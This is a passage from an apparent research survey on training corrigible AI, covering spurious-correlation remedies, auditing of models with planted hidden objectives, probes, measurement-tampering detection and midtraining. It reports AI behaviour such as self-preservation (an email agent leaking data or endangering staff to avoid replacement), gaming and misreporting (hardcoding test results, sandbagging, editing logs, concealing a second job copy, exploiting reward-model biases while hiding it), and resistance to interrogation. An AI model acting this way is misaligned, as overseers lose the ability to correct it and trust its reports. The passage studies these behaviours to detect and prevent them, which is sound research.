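Marks and colleagues had a harder case in mind. They cite concerns that, when people train language models on feedback, "overseer approval" and "desirable behavior" can predict the reward labels equally well. With the biographies, a person could remove the gender proxy without conflict examples, but approval is much harder to recognise than gender.

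Some newer methods can help identify which features to suspect. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) split an image classifier's internal activity into concepts and calculated, for each picture it got wrong, which concepts a small correction would add or remove. If correcting missed waterbirds tends to add "sea background", and correcting landbirds mistaken for waterbirds tends to remove it, the classifier probably uses the background as a proxy. Suppressing the suspect concepts raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds. In recognising blond hair in portraits, where gender was the known proxy, the gain was up to 10.4 points, but the suspect concepts matched gender only weakly.

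This method relies on a model's mistakes, and 5% of the researchers' training data were conflict examples. But a model that has learned the approval proxy makes no visible mistakes on the 1,000 records.

### Probes for what a model believes

If the tester already knows which fact matters, such as whether a second copy is running, they may not need to sort through features. They could instead use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the situation from a model's internal state.

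*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Mallen and colleagues, tests whether a probe can recover what a model represents as true when its answer is false. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained the probe only on prompts without "Bob", then tested whether it could find the correct answer on prompts with "Bob". *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes this procedure and repeats the experiment on other networks.

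The probe's training data are also ambiguous, because without Bob the truth and the model's own answer always agree, so the probe could learn to predict either. In the middle layers, probes mostly learned the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. As a hypothetical example, if the AUC were 0.95 without Bob and 0.45 with him, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.90. On questions harder than those in the probe's training data, the best method recovered 75%. A separate method that looked for unusual internal activity flagged the untruthful answers with an AUC of 0.95.

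This is encouraging because the probe could have learned to copy the model's output and mostly did not. But a probe for corrigibility would have to separate the truth from what an overseer believes, and it could instead learn to report the overseer's beliefs, like the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

The quirky models also made their errors in response to a single word that the researchers knew. A model that misreports a hidden copy because it expects nobody to look may represent the situation quite differently.

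### An audit of a model with a planted goal

In a real audit, nobody tells the investigators what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic planted a goal in a model and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate it. The goal was close to the approval proxy. The model had learned to exploit systematic biases in the reward models used in RLHF, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

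In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They first trained it on documents about some fifty supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or for needless decimal places. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases. The model also came to exploit five others that it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked.

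One of the supposed biases was a strong penalty for answers that admit to flaws in RLHF, so hiding the goal was a way of pursuing it. Before the final stage of training, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal what it was doing. The researchers then trained the model to resist such questions, and the confession rate fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator already knew the goal.

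They also tried having the model write the user's next message and having it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. These indirect approaches had exposed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, in the original exercise, but hardly ever worked in the replication.

A sparse autoencoder gave a better lead. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers became active when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending films or quoting a country's population. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry terms and other technical text, so an investigator who looked it up there might have dismissed it. The researchers did not run a new audit and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal.

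Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, inspect its features and search its training data. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Inspecting features and searching the training data were key to success. The company had developed the agents on the same exercise, so the figures may be too high for an unfamiliar model. The search also relied on the training data containing documents describing the goal. The 1,000 corrigibility records contain no document describing the approval proxy, only labels that fit it.

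### Later audits and the weak results for sparse features

AuditBench tests the tools on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator chats with each model, sometimes using one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeds if any guess is right.

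With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the models then often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained for. The best tools used only the model's outputs. A second language model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, and the investigator read the results, which raised success to as much as 58.0%.

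Sparse features helped in some cases. In one set of models, the investigator found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. With two of the tools that generated many prompts, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

Features were often related to the answer but didn't lead the investigator to it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its active features concerned the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. This difficulty matters less for corrigibility, because developers already have the approval proxy as a hypothesis to test.

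Their results also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Models that learned from documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models that learned from example conversations. For the conversation-trained models with the strongest training against confession, the average auditing success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Training on labelled records of behaviour is closer to training on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours planted by brief, narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

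A method for telling models apart can look better than it is when researchers try it already knowing which model is which. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an audit in which one team tried to identify which of ten models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Sparse autoencoders and probes showed promise, but the researchers explored them only after the audit, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so they do not count this as strong evidence that the team could have won with these methods.

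Audits work better when the model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models that sabotaged the company's work but had not been trained to hide it. A person working with an AI agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

### Asking the model about itself

Developers could also train a model to report on its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a role called the observer to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights but receives separate rewards, which depend only on accuracy. Some training questions ask how the assistant would respond if part of the prompt changed, and the researchers find the correct answer by making the change and sampling the assistant's responses.

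On held-out tests for behaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on code, the observer averaged an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a separate model that read the transcripts. Sharing weights seems to have mattered, because two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647. However, the cheating test had just 40 examples, and all the results come from one assistant.

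Asking the observer how the assistant would respond to a changed prompt suits the corrigibility problem, because the two rules would lead a system to act differently if the overseer could not see the logs. But the researchers can reward the observer only for answers they can check, which they do by sampling the assistant's responses to the changed prompt. If the assistant recognises that prompt as a test, those responses will be misleading, and the observer will learn to predict them.

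### Is approval a separable feature?

Some evidence suggests that large models represent their graders as something distinct. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's findings on two of its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the internal state away from the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Højmark and colleagues also expect any capable model to have separate concepts of a grader, a user and a developer, because it deals with each differently.

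Finding such a representation would not be enough to apply SHIFT. To keep people informed, a corrigible system must also represent what its overseer has seen and wrongly believes. A feature meaning "the overseer doesn't know about the second copy" would help a corrigible system decide what to report, but it would also help a system that follows the approval proxy decide what to leave out. Removing every feature that concerned the overseer, as a person could do with gender in the biographies, would therefore damage the corrigible system too.

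The two models differ in how they use the feature that represents whether the overseer will see the second copy, so a tester could run a different experiment by switching that feature on and off inside the model and watching what happens to the copy. A corrigible system should stop the copy or report it either way, while a system that follows the approval proxy should do so only when the feature indicates that the overseer will see it. This wouldn't require a convincing staged scenario, because the tester would change the model's belief directly. It would require an autoencoder or probe that finds the right feature, and a way to change it without disturbing anything else, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

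The experiment would be easiest to interpret for a crude proxy, such as the verdict of an automated grader that reads only the closing report. A well-informed person notices most hidden copies, so that person's approval depends on nearly the same facts as corrigibility and is harder to separate from it. The two differ only when the person makes a mistake, and a tester who makes the same mistakes would not know which feature to switch.

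## Adding examples in which proxy and concept disagree

The standard remedy for a shortcut is to add training examples in which the proxy and the concept disagree, such as photographs of cows on sand. A small share of these examples can be enough, as it was for the CoinRun agents when 2% of their training levels had the coin away from its usual place. But developers have to find the examples and label them correctly, and the training method has to give them enough influence on the model.

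### Birds on the wrong background

Researchers often compare such methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled them as waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, or landbirds, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear against oceans or lakes, and 95% of the landbirds appear against forests.

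| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of new pictures from this source and wrong on every conflict example, so average accuracy would hide the problem. Researchers instead measure accuracy in each of the four groups and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy, which would be zero for this classifier. The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so that even the rarest combinations have enough pictures to measure accuracy.

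Sagawa and colleagues first trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to minimise the average loss, as is standard. It classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. A large network can fit a few conflict examples as exceptions without changing the rule it applies to new pictures.

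### Giving the rare groups more weight

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. This requires a record of every training picture's group, so someone has to label the background as well as the bird. The algorithm gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It repeats three steps:

1. Take an example from one of the groups and calculate its loss.
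2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(*η* × loss), where *η* sets the speed of adjustment, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, three groups have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2. With *η* = 1, one update per group raises the fourth group's weight to about 0.69.

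With standard settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 76.9%. A network that fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little left to reduce in the worst one. The researchers therefore limited how closely the network could fit the data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and to 86.0% when training stopped after a single pass through the data. The same limits lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3% and 6.7%, respectively, because a network that can't fit everything reduces its average loss most by fitting the large groups.

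Small groups also lose more accuracy on new pictures. With the stronger penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. To compensate, the researchers added *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples. With *C* = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. After a search over all these settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group and 93.5% on average.

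The groups don't have to match the proxy exactly. One experiment used celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the concept to recognise and gender as the proxy. The researchers gave the algorithm labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender labels. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### Learning from the first network's mistakes

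In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid labelling the groups in the training data. They train one network briefly and collect the training pictures it gets wrong. They then train a second network on data in which those pictures appear many times. The method relies on the first network learning the proxy early, as the two-weight classifier did when 1% of its examples conflicted.

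On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19% of its mistakes. About half of its mistakes were waterbirds on water, probably because only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds. Repeating the waterbirds on water helped too. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when the researchers left them out of the repeated examples. Ordinary training reached 72.6% in the same study.

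The method still needs some group labels to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with labelled groups. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training. A validation set of 119 pictures was large enough to choose good settings, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

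Just Train Twice also assumes that the labels are right, because it can't distinguish a conflict example from a mislabelled one. Suppose the first model learned the intended concept from the 1,000 corrigibility records. Its apparent mistakes would include the ten records in which a misleading report fooled the overseer. If the second dataset repeated each of them 100 times, these wrong labels would outnumber the 990 accurate ones and train the second model to predict the overseer's judgments.

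### The network had learned to recognise the birds

In a network like ResNet-50, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the final layer scores each category with a weighted sum of those features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train the whole network in the ordinary way, then keep the earlier layers and fit a new final layer on a small set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. A penalty in this step pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

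Such a large improvement would be impossible unless the earlier layers had learned to recognise birds. The researchers tested this directly by training a network on a version of Waterbirds with no conflict examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

They also found that the network's score for a picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a gull adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest adds 5 points against. The total is −3, so the network answers "landbird", even though the gull still added its 2 points. Against a grey background that adds nothing, the same 2 points are enough for the right answer.

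A language model trained on corrigibility labels might represent whether people can correct it but base its actions mainly on what the overseer will accept.

### When a new final layer is not enough

Pretraining on ImageNet may have taught the network about birds before it was trained on Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues ran a second test without pretraining. They used joined pictures like those in Shah and colleagues' experiment on simplicity bias. The top half was a handwritten digit, which served as the proxy, and the bottom half was something harder to classify, which served as the intended concept. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A new final layer recovered the intended concept well if the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the halves disagreed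 in 1% of the training pictures, a new final layer worked in all three versions.

Last-layer retraining is least reliable when the proxy always matches the intended concept in the training data and the concept is much harder to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that neither this method nor Just Train Twice has a theoretical justification for its assumptions about learned features. In the case they analysed, an almost perfect proxy suppresses the intended feature, which would leave a new final layer with little information about the concept.

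A feature can also mix the proxy with the intended concept. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign cases have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. To balance the groups, they digitally added patches to some malignant images. The table gives the percentage accuracy in each group.

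| | Ordinary training | New final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The method found many more malignant lesions but misclassified more benign ones without a patch. Le and colleagues then mapped the image regions that activate individual units in the last set of features. Some units responded only to the patch, and retraining removed these. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one, and the new final layer kept some of them. Changing such a unit's weight changes how much it counts, but can't separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch. The researchers warn that the maps may be inaccurate.

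In a third case, the features may contain only part of the intended concept. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the final layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using pictures with repainted textures. On Geirhos and colleagues' test with conflicting cues, this raised the share of answers that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on the repainted pictures reached 81.4%. The faults that Burgert and colleagues described in the test probably don't account for such a large difference between networks evaluated on the same test.

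### The benchmark in 2026

The studies above are not directly comparable, because their ordinary-training baselines scored differently. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, reran several methods without group labels at any stage, including when choosing settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds. The first two columns of figures come from each method's original paper, where the researchers chose settings using a validation set with group labels.

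| Method | Ordinary training, original paper | With the method, original paper | With the method, 2026 test without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 63.7 | 91.4 | not applicable |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6 | 86.7 | 71.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 74.9 | 92.9 | 89.0 |

Ordinary training scored 69.1% in the 2026 test, so without group labels Just Train Twice lost most of its advantage over it, while last-layer retraining kept most of its own.

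Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, scored 90.1%. It starts from a trained network and gives more weight to held-out examples for which the network assigned a low probability to the correct label. It then finds the few directions in which the features of these examples vary most, and adjusts the final layer only along those directions. When the researchers adjusted the whole final layer instead, the score fell to 82.0%. The highest score in their comparison was 91.0%, for Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, a figure they took from that method's original paper.

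Researchers can probably learn little more from Waterbirds about which method is best. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on an equal mix of backgrounds scored 91.9% in its worst group, and the leading methods have nearly matched that score. Datasets where the relevant groups are unclear still provide harder tests. Gourabathina and colleagues found that Just Train Twice without group labels scored 67.2% in the worst group on records of heart patients, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training.

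They also prove a result about groups that developers fail to identify. Any population divided into groups contains at least one group for which, if group DRO leaves it out, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal solution does worse than ordinary training on the missing group. This doesn't imply that every missing group suffers, and group DRO can still help when the groups are incomplete. On a collection of online comments, group DRO with labels for only one identity, such as mentions of Muslims, raised accuracy in the worst of 16 groups from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%.

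### Classifiers that disagree

If the training data contain no conflict examples at all, there are no rare groups to give more weight. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) address this case in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They assume that developers also have unlabelled inputs of the kind the model will meet in use. Their method has two stages:

1. Train several classifiers that share most of a network. All of them must fit the labelled data, but the training also rewards them for giving statistically independent answers on the unlabelled inputs.
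2. Ask a person to label a few of the unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree, and keep the classifier that matches these labels best.

For example, suppose that every labelled waterbird is on water and every labelled landbird is on land, while the unlabelled pictures show each kind of bird on each background equally often. A classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background would agree on every labelled picture and on half the unlabelled ones. Knowing one classifier's answer on an unlabelled picture would then not help predict the other's, and the training rewards this independence. A classifier could also achieve independence trivially, for example by calling every unlabelled picture a landbird, so the method penalises classifiers whose overall proportions of waterbird and landbird answers differ from those in the labelled data.

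The second stage can need very few labels, because a person labels only the disputed pictures. With two classifiers that each follow their rule perfectly, one label is enough. In practice both will make mistakes, but if the better one is right on 90% of disputed pictures, choosing by a majority of three labels will be wrong about 3% of the time. With 16 classifiers, a person would need at least four labels, since each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates.

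This efficiency depends on three assumptions. The unlabelled inputs must include conflict examples, because the bird and background classifiers would agree on another thousand pictures of gulls at sea. One of the classifiers must have learned the intended concept. Two classifiers trained on the stars and moons might instead learn position and the number of white pixels, and choosing between them would not help. The person must also know the right answer, which is easier for a picture of a gull in a forest than for a record of an AI system's behaviour.

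### What the labeller has to know

For the approval proxy, crossing what happened with the overseer's verdict gives four groups, as in Waterbirds. The conflict examples are at the top right and bottom left:

| | Overseer approves | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System kept people informed and able to correct it | Accurate report of a job that stopped cleanly | Accurate report of an embarrassing fault, which a hurried overseer marks down |
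| System did not | Misleading report that conceals a second copy | Open refusal to stop |

The top-right group is easier to collect because a second reader only has to recognise that the report was honest. These records conflict with a rule of pleasing the first overseer, but they do little to expose concealment.

To find records for the bottom-left group, developers could inspect a random sample more thoroughly than the overseer did. But if ten of 1,000 records hide a second copy, a full investigation of 100 records would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Developers could instead stage the concealments themselves by starting a second copy of a job and pairing it with a report that doesn't mention it. They would know the correct label because they staged the event, just as Sagawa and colleagues knew every background because they had pasted it in.

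Classifiers trained to disagree could also help find real concealments. One might learn to predict the overseer's verdict, and another whether the activity logs match the report. The records on which they disagree would be worth investigating fully, even if nobody had thought of that kind of concealment before. But if the person judging those records read only the closing report, their answers would favour the approval proxy.

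Group DRO or last-layer retraining could then use the resulting records to train a classifier of corrigible behaviour. Last-layer retraining might need few of these records if the model already represents what happened separately from what the overseer believes. But if the model's features mix the two, as the units in the skin-lesion classifier mixed patches and lesions, the new layer could still rely partly on the proxy.

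### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for a similar problem. Measurement tampering means making several measurements indicate success when the intended outcome has not occurred. In the stopped-job example, the measurements might be the closing report, the first machine's activity log and an electricity meter. All three look right if the system stopped the job, but also if it moved the job to another building and edited the log.

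The benchmark consists of four sets of text examples. In each, a language model learns to predict the measurements from a description of the situation. Among the cases where every measurement indicates success, a detection method must then distinguish genuine successes from results of tampering. The measurements play the role of the overseer, and the tampered cases are conflict examples. The researchers know the real outcome in each case, so they can score the methods.

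The techniques the researchers tried did better than simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. This suggests that a model trained only to predict measurements can contain usable information about whether those measurements are genuine. The result doesn't show that detection would work on a system that tampers to satisfy its overseer, because the researchers built the cases and the model only had to predict the measurements.

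Examples of failed tampering may also help train detectors. If a system edits the log but not the meter, the two contradict each other, and developers can label that case without knowing any hidden facts. A detector trained on such cases might recognise successful tampering if both kinds involve similar internal processing. But it might instead learn to look for contradictions, and would then miss successful tampering.

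### How far informed labels reach

Labelled examples of concealment penalise a model that only tries to satisfy the original overseer, but the model can instead learn to satisfy whoever supplies the better labels. Staged examples also share features that real concealments may lack. If developers always hide the second copy on another machine in the same building, a model could learn to check only that building's machines. A test set made in the same way would not reveal this, just as a Waterbirds score does not show whether a classifier would recognise a gull on a city street.

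Another difficulty arises when developers use a corrected classifier to train an agent, because the agent earns reward for whatever the classifier accepts, including what it still accepts by mistake. The agent can also behave in ways that do not appear in the labelled records. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval increased the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The frequency of such mistakes in a fixed set of records is therefore a poor guide to how often they would occur after further training.

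More knowledgeable labellers make fewer mistakes, so a model has less incentive to learn those mistakes. However, the labels then also contain fewer cases that distinguish the labeller's judgement from the truth. If a labeller with full access to the logs is wrong about one record in 10,000, a set of 1,000 records has only about a 10% chance of containing such an error. Otherwise, the data fit corrigibility and that labeller's approval equally well.

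## Steering generalisation when the data stay ambiguous

Developers who have no informative examples can still try to influence which rule a model learns from ambiguous ones, either by changing what the model knows before it sees them or by changing the prompt that accompanies them. Which rules training favours depends partly on what a network has already learned, so either method could in principle make the intended rule easier to learn than the proxy. Researchers have tried both on language models, with effects ranging from very large to almost none.

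### Two reasons to like cream cheese

Some AI companies write a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describes how they want their models to behave. They then fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that this can fail because the conversations show what the assistant does but leave open why. They add a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on machine-written documents that discuss the specification and its reasons in the style of ordinary pretraining text.

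Their demonstration uses deliberately ambiguous data. The fine-tuning conversations express preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favour affordable things, favour American things, or just like those cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

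The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, topics that never come up in the cheese conversations. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less.

A model could become more pro-American simply because it has trained on many pro-American documents, whatever it then makes of the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to separate the two effects. They repeated the experiment on models from six developers and calculated an interaction for each value:

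*T*(documents, cheese) − *T*(no documents, cheese) − *T*(documents, no cheese) + *T*(no documents, no cheese)

Here *T* is how strongly the model expresses the value after each combination of training. The result is positive only if the documents and cheese conversations together raise *T* by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Llama it was +0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 (indistinguishable from zero) for affordability. Of the twelve combinations of model and value, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no reliable interaction. In three models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the pattern is rough, but it suggests that documents don't reliably determine how a model generalises from ambiguous examples.

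### An email agent that learns it will be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on behaviour with higher stakes than in the cheese experiment. The model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They fine-tuned the models only on short conversations with no tools and no threat of replacement.

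The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining first, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither stage alone came close to the combined result. Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data the models needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of data. However, Qwen3-32B also approached zero without midtraining when it was fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning. At that point the test was too easy to distinguish the methods.

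The researchers then compared three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the reasons for them, and a third added detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the second. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Sub-rules lowered this to 12% and explanations to 2%.

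This comes closer to testing corrigibility than the coding studies of reward-seeking do, because the agent has to accept its own replacement. But the score is based on harmful actions, and a model that expected a grader to punish them would also avoid them.

One reader of the online version of *Model Spec Midtraining* argued that a model should learn the specification before it has any concept of itself, because a model that already understands its situation might conclude that its developers want it to display certain characteristics, and play along. One of the researchers replied that by default they midtrain a base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, except in the replacement experiments, where they started from models that already had chat training. The researcher also conceded that a capable model might later work out that some of its training documents were synthetic.

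### The Charter and the cheapest crew

Baines and colleagues designed a harder test of whether midtraining can determine which of two rules a model learns. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk could follow the Charter, a set of rules about which crews qualify and whose turn it is, or maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

In one of their examples, five crews apply for a voyage, and the Charter selects a crew called Kest because only Kest has enough skill. Kest also quotes the lowest price, 405 coins against 510 for the next cheapest, so a profit-maximising clerk would select Kest too. If Kest's fixed fee were 160 coins higher, the Charter would still select Kest, but another crew would be cheapest. The researchers could therefore make as many ambiguous or conflicting examples as they liked by changing the prices.

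The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. They then gave the models general training in following instructions, followed by 8,192 examples of assigning crews. In the first version, all the examples were ambiguous. In two others, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with conflict examples that all favoured the same rule. They then tested every model on new conflict cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose the Charter's crew.

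| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated text | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| Profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |

(In the bottom middle cell, 38% of the answers were unreadable.)

The first column supports Li and colleagues. The same ambiguous examples produced a model that follows the Charter or one that almost never does, depending on the documents. In the second column, 164 examples undid most of this effect. Documents about the Charter still raised the rate at which the model followed it from 5% to 13%, but this gain of 8 percentage points compares with 53 in the first column. Using about five times as many tokens of Charter documents raised the rate only to 17%.

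The other 8,028 examples fit both rules equally well, so every example that could distinguish the rules favoured profit. On this view, the models learned the rule that the informative examples supported. The documents gave them an initial preference that lasted only while no examples contradicted it. The same thing happened in the other direction, though less completely. Models that had trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew in 92% of cases after ambiguous examples, and in 46% after training in which 2% of the examples favoured the Charter.

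The models probably favoured the profit rule from the start. After ambiguous examples alone, the model with unrelated documents chose the cheapest crew 55% of the time and the Charter's crew 37% of the time. Comparing prices is a familiar task, whereas the researchers made up the Charter's seven clauses. That may be why 2% of examples pushed models further towards profit than towards the Charter.

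Asking the models about the Charter would not have exposed the change. The model with 2% profit examples scored about as well as the uncontaminated one on a quiz about the Charter's clauses, and it recited the rules when asked how it would choose a crew. It was also about as likely as the uncontaminated one to say that it preferred following rules to making money. The difference appeared only when the models had to assign crews. The contaminated model chose the Charter's crew much less often as that crew became more expensive, while the uncontaminated one chose it at about the same rate regardless of price.

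These experiments mostly use one training run per condition and one invented task, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better methods than the published ones they followed. They found the same reversal in two smaller models, though, and a weaker version of it in Li and colleagues' own setting. They also retrained Qwen2.5-32B on the conversations about self-preservation, with 2% of the answers replaced by ones that contradicted the specification. Harmful actions in the replacement test rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, and reached 65% without it. Once 20% of the answers contradicted the specification, the midtrained model was no better than the original. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% did.

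### Rules that the examples leave out

Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, so they hope a model will also apply the parts of a specification that its examples don't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the Charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. One disqualifies a crew that has already made three voyages that week, and the other breaks ties in favour of crews that have been passed over more often. All the examples now favoured the Charter, and the models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly whether or not they had trained on Charter documents.

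On the two remaining clauses, Charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53%, but Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. Part of the improvement came from worked examples in the documents, since it shrank in both models when the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions of clerks who honour the two clauses.

In another experiment, the documents described a fictional new version of Python in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons. The researchers fine-tuned the models on code that used four of the new rules. During this fine-tuning, the models began to use four other rules, which they had seen only in the documents, less often. The models may have learned that the new language consisted only of what the examples showed, an interpretation that also fits the examples.

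The training method used after midtraining also matters. The models described so far learned from demonstrations of correct assignments. Baines and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 26B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the right crew. Both methods used ambiguous cases. The paper reports that the Charter model's advantage over a control was 34% after demonstrations, although its full results imply about 20 percentage points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage was 8%, and all the models chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than not. When allowed to reason in writing, the model often considered ideas from the Charter, sometimes quoting the documents word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers can't yet tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

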